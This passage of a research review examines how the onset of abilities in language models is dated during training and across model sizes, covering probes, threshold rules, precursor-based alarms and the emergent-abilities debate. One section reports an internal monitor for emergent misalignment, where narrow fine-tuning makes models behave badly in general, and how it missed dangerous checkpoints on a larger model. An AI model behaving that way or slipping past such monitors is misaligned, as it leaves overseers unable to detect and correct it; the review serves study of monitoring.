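Reblitz-Richardson used a transfer test to separate meaning from vocabulary. The 200 context pairs are divided into four constructions of 50, in which the moral difference depends on the motive for an action, the person it affects, its consequence or the roles of the people involved. In one pair, a man gives his last loaf to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three constructions and scored it on the fourth, where almost all the words that distinguish the two halves of a pair are new.

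In this test, the probe averaged 0.848 on the fully trained model, compared with 0.598 for word counts. On the early checkpoints, its score rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.667 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 0.82. The same property therefore has several onset dates in one model.

| Rule | Onset (step) |
|---|---|
| Transfer score above the word-count floor of about 0.60 | by 2,000 |
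| Transfer score past 0.70 | by 3,000 |
| Average over layers reaches 0.70, single runs | 4,000 to 7,000 |
| Average over layers reaches 0.70, mean of four runs | 5,000 |
| Transfer score level | about 9,000 |

The transfer score passes 0.70 about 2,000 steps before the ordinary score does, which is odd because transfer should be the harder test. The most likely explanation is the choice of layers, since the signal is strongest in layers 8 to 10 and averaging over all 16 dilutes it.

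The transfer result is much better evidence than the original onset, but it does not prove that the model combines words into a moral judgement. The words that differ are still mildly pleasant ("protect", "safe", "innocent") or unpleasant ("humiliate", "hurt", "guilty"). A probe could learn that contrast from three constructions and use it on the fourth. The transfer score also first rises above its floor at about the step where the sentiment probe passes 0.70.

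Some pairs count against this explanation. "Hungry" is hardly a more pleasant word than "wealthy", yet transfer reached at least 0.80 on every construction in the fully trained model. Applying the sentiment probe to the context pairs would show how much of the signal is just tone.

### Midpoints and shares of the final score

Many earlier studies avoided a single fixed mark and scaled it to the model's own performance. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted their rule from research on children, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children produce it. They followed 611 words through the training of four language models, measuring each word's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct word. High surprisal means a poor prediction. A word counted as learned when a smooth curve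 fitted to its surprisal crossed the midpoint:

cutoff = (surprisal under random guessing + lowest surprisal reached) / 2

Both rules use 50%, but one refers to half of a group of children and the other to half of a single model's improvement. The midpoint is also an undemanding standard because surprisal is logarithmic. If a word's surprisal falls from 15 bits to 5, the cutoff is 10 bits, where the model typically gives the correct word a probability of about one in a thousand, compared with one in 32 at its best. Word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the models' dates but only about 1% in children's, so using 50% in both rules does not make the two kinds of date comparable.

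*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used higher thresholds, counting the steps RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, needed to reach 90%, 95% or 97% of its best score. Scores on grammar probes made 97% of their improvement within the first fifth of training, while most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best scores. But on one reasoning test the untrained network scored highest, so a rule based on a share of the best score would date that ability to step 0, although performance only got worse from there.

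*Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports a similar order in a model trained on 100 languages. It dates each ability to the step at which the model reached 98% of its best score. Probes for which words in a sentence depend on each other reached that mark by step 20,000 of 1.5 million in every language tested. Judging whether one sentence follows from another took more than 100,000 steps in most languages. The best score on this second task was between 54% and 63%, depending on the language. The 98% mark was therefore little more than one percentage point below the best score, so noise in the scores can easily change the date.

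An onset threshold defined as a share of the final score can fall below chance. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from different random starting points and tested them on 96 kinds of grammatical and semantic contrast. Each test item offered two sentences, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They dated each skill to the step at which accuracy reached 90% of its final value. For a model that ends at 55%, that threshold is 49.5%, and a model that only guesses could well pass it.

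The order of skills was fairly consistent across the 48 copies, with an average correlation of 0.74. Copies of one model trained on the same text should end with similar scores, so a mark set as a share of the final score is almost a fixed mark for them. This may explain why relative marks gave a consistent order here but not between the different models in the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues.

Evanson and colleagues also found that 95% of the skills were improving within the first 300 steps, including those that finished last. The 90% rule therefore largely orders skills by how fast they improved, and an above-chance rule might have put many of the starting dates close together. A score above chance also did not always show that the models had learned the grammar. On the hardest agreement test, they did well when a nearby noun matched the verb, but no better than chance when it did not.

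All these rules work best when a score rises and stays up. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, found that several measures of word knowledge rise and fall during training. A midpoint is therefore unsuitable, so they dated a word to the point where its curve settled and the value stayed close to neighbouring ones. This rule works for falling curves, but it can also date a word whose score settles at a poor level. For most pairs of their nine measures, the dates were weakly or negatively correlated, so the choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of cutoff.

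*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) partly addresses the arbitrary cutoff by reporting each date both at the 50% cutoff and as an average over cutoffs from 50% to 95%. It also replaces the usual single S-shaped curve with a double one, because the single curve fitted the data unreliably.

Error margins also help, but they cover only some of the uncertainty. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the scores of OLMo-2 7B as it learns to pick up patterns from examples in a prompt. For four-choice questions on combinations missing from the examples, the fitted curve crosses its threshold at 1,464 billion training tokens, with a 95% interval from 1,270 to 1,675 billion. When the questions use codes instead of suffixes, the curve crosses at 143 billion, about a tenth as many. The interval accounts for variation in the sample of questions but not for this change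 in format.

### What a saturated probe misses

An evaluation is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. OLMo's moral-word probe reached 0.942 at step 4,000, about 0.4% of the way through the model's full training, and stayed close to 0.95 for the other 32,000 steps in the study. An alarm tied to this probe would go off almost immediately and then give no information about later progress. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) had already reported a similar plateau in ALBERT, another model that fills in missing words. Probes for parts of speech and phrase structure improved quickly for 100,000 steps and then stopped improving.

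Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how easily the probe's success breaks down. Two probes can both be 95% accurate even though one has a wide gap between the two kinds of sentence and the other has hardly any. Adding random noise to the activations should reveal the difference:

critical noise = the smallest noise level, from a fixed list, at which the probe's accuracy falls below 0.60

This seemed to work at first. Average critical noise rose from 0.5 at step 0 to 18.3 at step 4,000, then fell to 4.7 by step 36,000 while accuracy barely changed. At the end, late layers also tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones.

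Most of this reflected the size of the activations, whose typical magnitude grows about eightfold, from roughly 0.13 in the early layers to 1.0 in the late ones. Noise of size 1.0 is therefore about eight times as large as the signal in an early layer but about equal to it in a late one. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer at every checkpoint to the same magnitude, the difference between late and early layers shrank to about twofold. The long decline also disappeared, and critical noise instead rose from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The measure was meant to reveal change after saturation, but the corrected version shows almost none on this probe.

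Weak evidence remains for a smaller claim, that noise can separate models that accuracy cannot. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on moral stories, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary text by Darwin. The best layer's accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three copies, but the copy trained on statements failed at lower noise. Rescaling removed about two-thirds of the gap between the copies, leaving a difference of 0.44 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.91) between the copy trained on statements and the one trained on stories. The evidence is weak because each text had only one fine-tuning run.

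Saturation is even more abrupt in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained largely on computer code. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, trained probes to tell whether a piece of Python was doing its usual job, for example whether the word "for" began a loop or appeared in a comment. On the untrained model, the median accuracy of 164 probes was 0.653, and none reached 0.99. On each of the three trained checkpoints tested, between 145 and 148 probes scored 0.99 or above. The first checkpoint came after 1,000 steps and the last after about two trillion tokens. The probes' margin, which measures how clearly they separate the two cases, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8, so it does not give an obvious date either.

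Wilam instead measures individual neurons. For each one, the method compares its average response when the Python element does its usual job with its average response when the same word appears in another role. Repeating this with a second set of prompts shows how much the result varies by chance. Between neighbouring checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, the pattern across neurons typically changed by 3.6 to 8.6 times this chance variation. This suggests that checkpoint spacing, not noise, limits how precisely the method can date a change. But both sets of prompts share the same basic code structures, and Wilam found that the difference between their results understates the full uncertainty.

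Whether the response grew during training also depends on the scale used to measure it. It grew for 144 of 169 Python elements relative to each neuron's ordinary variation, but shrank for 148 of them in raw units. The results differ because the ordinary variation shrank faster than the response.

The more useful evidence comes from switching off the 5% of neurons that respond most strongly to an element. Wilam did this for 16 elements and measured the added prediction error at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token. The median extra error, relative to switching off random neurons, was 0.06 at the first trained checkpoint, 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of the main training run. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Over the same period, median probe accuracy rose from 0.998 to 0.999.

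## Networks that hold the answer before they give it

A probe that succeeds early in training is useful as an alarm only if the matching behaviour comes later. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for looking inside models on safety grounds, because a model that suddenly gains a dangerous skill is far harder to contain than one that develops predictably. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that internal monitoring can give earlier notice where a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, but warn that nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually take a finished model, identify the part responsible for an ability, and go back through saved checkpoints to see when that part formed. They therefore never have to decide in advance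 whether to sound an alarm, and they seldom include runs in which the ability fails to appear.

### Right digits and wrong answers

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* compares internal and behavioural dates. It trained six small models, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying digits, reversing them, sorting them, comparing two numbers, parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones), addition, multiplication and remainders after division. It dates acquisition by the rule given earlier, which requires at least 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row, and measures accuracy on 1,000 questions.

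The study ran probes on all but the largest of the six model sizes. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, a probe on the final layer scored higher than the model itself at all five sizes. The table gives the range across these sizes for five of the tasks, at middle difficulty.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0–47% | 76–96% |
| Parity | 42–49% | 87–94% |
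| Addition | 29–49% | 75–84% |
| Remainders | 46–50% | 79–82% |
| Multiplication | 44–49% | 76–81% |

The two columns measure different things, as the paper acknowledges. The model is scored on whole answers, while the probe is scored on each character. This matters especially for multiplication, where answers have up to three digits. A model that got each digit right 76% of the time, with independent errors, would get a three-digit answer right 0.76³ = 44% of the time. The smallest model scored 44% when its probe scored 76%, so the probe may have had no advantage. Copying is better evidence of an advantage, because the smallest model copied none of the five-digit strings correctly, although 81% accuracy per digit would give about 35%.

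The paper also cautions that the probe can learn to solve the task itself. On number comparison, it scored highly even when the network had random weights. Parity probes can also score highly without finding the answer, because the models write "ODD" or "EVEN" one letter at a time and the first letter determines the rest. If every letter counts, a probe that guesses the first letter and fills in the rest will score about 86%, almost as high as the weakest parity probes. The behavioural mark is no better for parity, since a model that always answers "EVEN" gets about half the questions right.

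Nor does the table give much of a lead. Checkpoints at this stage were 100 steps apart, so the probe was ahead by at least 100 steps, but the study does not date the probe's own onset. The long leads it reports come from RankMe, the early internal sign mentioned in the first section, which estimates how many independent directions the activations spread over:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total spread (the sum of the singular values) that lies along direction i. If the activations spread equally over k directions, RankMe is k. In every model and on every task, it fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. The study calls this a precursor if the low point comes before acquisition. On the three hard tasks (addition, remainders and multiplication), models acquired the middle difficulty between steps 2,600 and 6,900, so the low point led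 by roughly 1,600 to 6,700 steps.

This result is weaker than it sounds because RankMe reaches its low point in the same early window for every task, so anything a model learns after step 1,000 necessarily comes later. An alarm based on the low point would go off in every run, including those in which the model never gains the ability. The study's tests of Pythia models on an object-ordering puzzle provide a likely example. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe hit its low at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before accuracy reached 24%. RankMe followed the same early course in the 410-million-parameter model, whose accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%.

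### A finer test of behaviour

Internal signals can also look early because the behavioural test is crude. In the same study, the log-probability the model assigned to the correct answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. Accuracy at that midpoint was only 0% to 15%, and the paper reasonably does not count this as acquisition. The rise could still serve as a warning, since a warning does not have to show that the model can already do the task.

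With this finer measure, the internal signal often no longer comes before acquisition. In the 85-million-parameter model, RankMe reached its low point before acquisition on 89% of the hard tasks when acquisition was dated by accuracy. That share fell to 22% when acquisition was dated to the point where log-probability had made half of its gain, and to zero when it was dated to a quarter of the gain.

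Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether a probe can find information in a model's activations that its output scores lack. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), Pythia models read six name-word pairs, then some distracting text, and had to recall the word paired with one name. At the end of training, a probe found the right word in 225 of the 272 cases where the 1.4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly. The output scores may have contained the same information, because a model's answer shows only its top-scoring candidate. To compare the two, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on the final activations and another on the output scores, and tested both on new wording. On the model's errors, the classifiers were right 14% and 18% of the time, respectively, with no detectable advantage for the activations. Both rates are close to the one in six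 expected from guessing among the listed words. With only 20 training examples per word, the test could easily have missed a small difference.

As in the layer studies, changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained a small image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted it for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When the researchers strengthened the internal directions for the requested properties, all five succeeded from about step 6,000. Exaggerating the colour values in the prompt worked just as early. The 2,000-step lead was therefore an elicitation gap that a tester could have found without access to the internals.

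### One probe score and four floors

In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026), behavioural tests gave almost no warning of a new ability. The study trained a 30-million-parameter model to follow chains of relations between invented entities, with 40 possible answers. Training moved on to longer chains when the model got more than 95% of new questions right. When the questions were in English-like sentences, the model needed 13,055 epochs (rounds of training) to reach that level on three-step chains. During those epochs, its accuracy on four-step chains never exceeded 3 out of 40 and ended at zero. Once four-step chains were added to the training data, the model passed 95% on them within eight epochs.

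Lam-Muir trained probes to predict the eventual answer to questions the model had not yet answered correctly. The probes scored 0.056 on the sentence version and 0.102 on a separately trained version that used symbols. The table compares these scores with four possible floors.

| Floor | Sentences: floor | Sentences: probe's margin | Symbols: floor | Symbols: probe's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
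| Uniform guessing | 0.025 | +0.031 | 0.025 | +0.077 |
| Untrained network | 0.025 | +0.031 | 0.046 | +0.056 |
| Answer frequencies | 0.048 | +0.008 | 0.046 | +0.056 |
| Best of 1,000 shuffles | 0.066 | −0.010 | 0.064 | +0.038 |

On the sentence version, the probe scores more than twice as high as uniform guessing, but it gets just one more question right in every 127 than guessing based on how common each answer is. An alarm set at twice the uniform-guessing score would have gone off for both versions, while one set at twice the score from guessing by answer frequency would have gone off only for the symbol version.

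For the sentence version, the p-value of 0.013 comes from a comparison with shuffled labels, which averaged 0.0285. It is good evidence that the probe detects something, but not that it detects more than the answer frequencies. Requiring the probe to beat the best single shuffle would be too strict for one planned test, since it would allow a false-positive rate of only about one in 1,000. Answer frequencies seem the right minimum, and by that standard the sentence version gave hardly any warning. The symbol version did give a real signal, but its probe was right only one time in ten, which is far short of having the answer.

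### Questions that leave the sample

Both scores come from fixed points in training, so they give no lead time. Lam-Muir planned to repeat the probe at successive checkpoints to see when its score starts to rise, but found that the resulting curve would be meaningless because a question qualified for the probe only while the model was still getting it wrong.

Suppose a probe predicts the answers to 60 questions with 10% accuracy and to 40 others with 4% accuracy, for an average of 7.6%. If the model then learns to answer the first 60, they leave the sample and the average drops to 4%, although the probe's accuracy on each group of questions hasn't changed. If the model learns to answer the other 40 first, the average rises to 10%, which looks like an ability forming.

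A fixed set of questions would solve this, so Lam-Muir looked for one that covered all 40 answers, with at least two questions per answer, and stayed eligible for several checkpoints. No such set existed, even for two neighbouring checkpoints. Only 54.6% of eligible questions were still eligible one checkpoint later, and none stayed eligible for the whole stage. Lam-Muir reported that the curve was impossible to evaluate and never collected the activations for it.

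The study of eight tasks avoids this problem because its probes used the same kinds of question whether or not the model could answer them, but other studies may not. Any count of how often a probe is right when the model is wrong is based on the model's errors, and that group changes as the model improves. The 272 errors in the Pythia experiment are one such group.

### Forecasts tested on runs that never succeed

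*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) addresses the lack of failed runs by creating them. It studies induction, the ability to predict B when A reappears after text containing "A B". Induction depends on an attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens the model uses. A head that selects the immediately preceding token forms first, and the paper uses this previous-token head as the precursor.

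Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The event is the first time a model predicts a repeated random sequence better than a new one by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A 2-nat difference means the model gives the correct token about seven times the probability it would in a new sequence. Howe used a fixed threshold because an earlier one, set at 50% of each run's maximum, had failed twice, once because a late outlier in a public model inflated the maximum.

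The alarm goes off at most once per run, when the previous-token score reaches 0.10. Lead time is counted in training steps. An alarm that comes after the event scores zero, and a run with an event but no alarm counts as a miss.

Howe then built 15 runs in which induction could not develop. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so induction would not have helped the model. The other five used a model with a single layer, and induction needs more than one. These runs are better negatives than ordinary runs that fall short, which might have succeeded with more training. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs that set off the alarm. The protocol chooses thresholds on training runs only and allows a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. It also requires at least five negatives in each part of the data, and a part with only five can have no false alarms under the 5% cap.

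The alarm's timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the timing of the event, and its median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training steps before the event. But a rule based on training loss, with the best possible threshold, had the same correlation and a median lead of only 50 steps. Howe reports correlation and lead together because an alarm that goes off just as the ability arrives would rank the runs perfectly but give no advance warning.

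Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new settings. For the change in learning rate, Howe replaced the fixed delay between alarm and event with a proportional one.

| Setting | Events inside forecast interval | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, held-out seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 975 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 |
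| New learning rate | 5 of 5 | 0 | not given |
| Trap language, precursor alone | not given | 10 of 10 | not given |
| Trap language, precursor and behaviour | not given | 0 of 10 | 1,900 |

In the trap language, the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, so the precursor forms whether or not induction can follow, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was blocked. Howe fixed the alarm by also requiring an early, partial improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The best alarm in the study therefore combines an internal measurement with a behavioral one.

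The trap also shows how much a false-alarm rate depends on the choice of negatives. Howe describes the alarm as certified because the version suited to each language produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. But a true rate of 8.7% would still give a 5% chance of that result. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm, and all of them would have to be of a kind that might occur in use.

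### How much the precursor adds

For induction, much of the timing is predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this equation:

updates until induction heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences per update and C is their length in tokens. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates. The equation leaves out model size, which made no significant difference, and it held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. It makes the same prediction for every run with the same set-up, so it cannot explain differences between Howe's 30 runs. But those differences were modest, with all the events falling between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Anyone who knew that range could guess its midpoint every time and be wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe's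 forecast interval narrows this to about 150 steps either side.

That precision depends on keeping the same training recipe. Halving the learning rate multiplied the delay between alarm and event by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. Across 80 runs, the median alarm came 84% of the way to the event, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,500 then predicts an event between steps 6,105 and 7,480. This interval is almost four-fifths as wide as the spread between the original runs, so the new rule is useful mainly for new recipes and adds little where earlier runs of the same recipe exist.

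*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) extends the evidence to other models. Its forecasts from the previous-token head, made with all constants fixed beforehand, came within 25% of the true date for all six held-out models, with a median error of 5%. These forecasts also concern only induction.

### What a frontier developer would lack

Howe lists several obstacles to applying this result to a frontier model. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor. A developer has one large training run, not 30, and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. A new training recipe can break the calibration. Nobody knows why the alarm comes at about 84% of the way, or whether the figure would be the same for another ability or architecture.

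The precursor is the hardest of these to identify. Researchers knew which attention head to watch because they had already analyzed models that could do induction. They can't do this for a capability that no model has yet. Studying a smaller or earlier model with a weak form of the ability might help, but only if later models develop it in the same way.

Blocked runs look more feasible. Barez and colleagues describe 6.9-billion-parameter models that did not acquire the targeted knowledge because their developers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data. Such models could serve as negatives for a biological-weapons alarm, though training dozens of them would be expensive. The set would also need traps, which are models that learn plenty of harmless biology and may therefore form the same internal parts.

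Recipe changes already cause monitoring failures in larger models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal monitor for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It detects emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. This is a tendency rather than a capability, but the monitoring problem is the same. On new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. When applied without recalibration to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same type of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on data from that model reduced the misses to 16.4%.

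Even where the alarm was accurate, it was rarely early. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it came before the behaviour crossed its threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use it to decide when to run behavioural tests, which take more resources.

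## Model size: the dispute over emergent abilities

A developer who can afford only one large training run can still train and test smaller models first. How much warning this gives depends on how the ability grows with model size. If scores climb steadily, the developer can roughly predict the large model's score from the smaller ones. If scores stay at chance and then jump, the developer can't tell from a small model's failure whether the jump is one doubling in size away or ten.

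In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of apparent leaps and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against scale, this means near-random results up to some point and results well above random after it. This is an above-chance onset with the added requirement that the score then rises a long way. Deciding what counted as "near-random" took judgement, and two of the researchers labelled 210 tasks by hand from BIG-Bench, a large shared collection of tests for language models.

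One of their curves uses MMLU, a four-choice exam on 57 subjects. Chinchilla models with 0.4, 1.4 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did no better than guessing (25%). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports a score of 67.6% for the next model in the family, which had 70 billion parameters. That last step multiplied the training compute by 66, or about six doublings, with no model in between. The invented curve in the first section rises gradually from detectably above chance to 90% of its gain in 4.7 doublings, so a similar rise could fit inside this gap and look like a leap.

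Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that performance might look smooth across a denser series of models, but argues that the flat results below the threshold would still not have predicted the rise. This lack of predictability is what matters to a developer who has only the flat results.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 first rose above near-zero scores at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA did so at 68 billion, with about five times the compute. On 14 other tasks, Google's later PaLM model beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, both more than twice that size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

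### Ten tokens, all of them right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of these leaps come from the scoring. Exact match, a common rule, gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then for an answer of L tokens

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

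The table works this out for ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right | At most one token wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 99.6% |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, it makes an average of 1.5 fewer mistakes per ten-token answer, while its exact-match score rises from 11% to 60%. If onset is defined as a fixed exact-match score of 50%, it occurs only when the model gets 93% of tokens right.

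Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The test would need about 3,100 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the leaps became gradual improvements. When they kept exact-match scoring but generated more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

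Multiple-choice scoring has a similar problem. A question's score jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable, even if its probability has only risen from 34% to 36%. LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in small image models, for instance by counting only the reconstructions whose error fell below a cutoff.

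"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring. I find this less persuasive than the paper's experiments, because if most tasks used those two scoring rules, most of the leaps would appear under them anyway.

Strict scoring does not make a curve steeper in quite the way the argument suggests, either. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that the loss per token (the negative logarithm of p) falls as a power of model size N:

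loss per token = (c/N)^a, so whole answer right = exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

Here c and a are positive constants. For the score to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss has to fall 22-fold, whether the answer has one token or ten. A longer answer shifts the curve toward larger models but doesn't change its slope on a logarithmic axis. If quadrupling the model size halves the loss, a model has to be 100 times as large to reach a given score on a ten-token answer as on a one-token answer, and going from 10% to 90% still takes a nearly 500-fold increase in size. Exact-match scoring can therefore explain a long flat stretch and a late onset, but a rise from near zero to near perfect within one or two doublings of model size requires the per-token loss itself to fall fast.

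The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They had also found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved in small models whose scores were still at chance. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, and did not rule out that language models could have such abilities.

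### What partial credit leaves unexplained

Some sudden jumps in performance remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored training checkpoints on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, by accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score. All three measures began to improve when the model's general training loss fell below the same level. In his reply, Wei points to a task of transcribing phonetic symbols, on which even the loss has a large kink. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports jumps in several continuous measures at once.

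The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for leaps across BIG-Bench can also miss them. It divides the range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring models, calculated as the square root of the median squared step. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5, which is too low for the ability to count as emergent despite the final jump of 70 points.

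Partial credit can also be misleading. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so counting wrong digits scores them equally, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. A measure like this can rise smoothly without tracking progress in learning to add.

For early warning, a smooth measure is useful only if it predicts the strict measure in advance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that researchers devised the smooth measures only after they had seen the jumps. It also doubts that anyone could easily find one for a task such as planning a biological attack. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the critique does not explain how to predict which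 measures will jump. Howe's 30 induction runs provide a little evidence for her objection. Copying improved gradually before each jump, but this improvement had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the timing of the jump.

Even a good per-token score may not predict the whole-answer score. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and 80% of tokens right on the other half. Its per-token average is 90%, for which the table gives a whole-answer score of 35%, but it will answer 55% of the questions correctly. The table assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not really independent.

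Which score matters for danger depends partly on whether an attacker can fix the model's mistakes. Wei argues that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful, and CSET makes the same point about models that can almost do something. That holds for an attack that fails if any step fails, but an attacker with some skill might repair a step. If the ten tokens are ten steps, a person who can fix one mistake raises the overall success rate from 11% to 38% when the success rate per step is 0.80, and from 35% to 74% when it is 0.90. So the capability threshold should probably use a whole-task score, with a realistic amount of human help, and the alert threshold should use partial credit, which starts to rise earlier.

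### Two hundred copies of the same model

The models studied in these two papers are long out of date, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The curves in the two earlier papers mostly show one trained model at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of a model at each size, changing only the random seed. In their main experiment, they trained 200 small models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 12 in one series and the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12 in the other.

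At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the most common score jumped. The average score and the share of copies with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, except for an abrupt increase when successful copies first appeared, at three layers in one series and two heads in the other. Zhao and colleagues consider these sizes the minimum capacity for the task. Most copies succeeded only at larger sizes.

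The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the onset. It assumes that a copy scores 90% if it learns the task and zero if it doesn't, and that only the share of copies that learn the task changes with size. The last column gives, for each size, the chance that a developer who trains one copy per size first succeeds at that size.

| Parameters | Copies that succeed | Best of 200 copies | Median | Mean | First success with one copy per size |
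|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 million | 5% | 90% | 0% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 40 million | 20% | 90% | 0% | 18% | 19% |
| 80 million | 40% | 90% | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| 160 million | 60% | 90% | 90% | 54% | 27% |
| 320 million | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 16% |

With a fixed threshold of 60%, the onset is at 20 million parameters for the best copy, 160 million for the median and 320 million for the mean. The median jumps because the share of copies that succeed passes one half, although nothing special happens at that size. A developer with one copy per size could see the onset at any size from 20 million parameters up, or, 2% of the time, not at all.

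The best-copy onset depends on the number of copies, much as the above-chance onset depends on the number of questions. With 10 copies instead of 200, the chance of seeing any success at 20 million parameters is only 40%.

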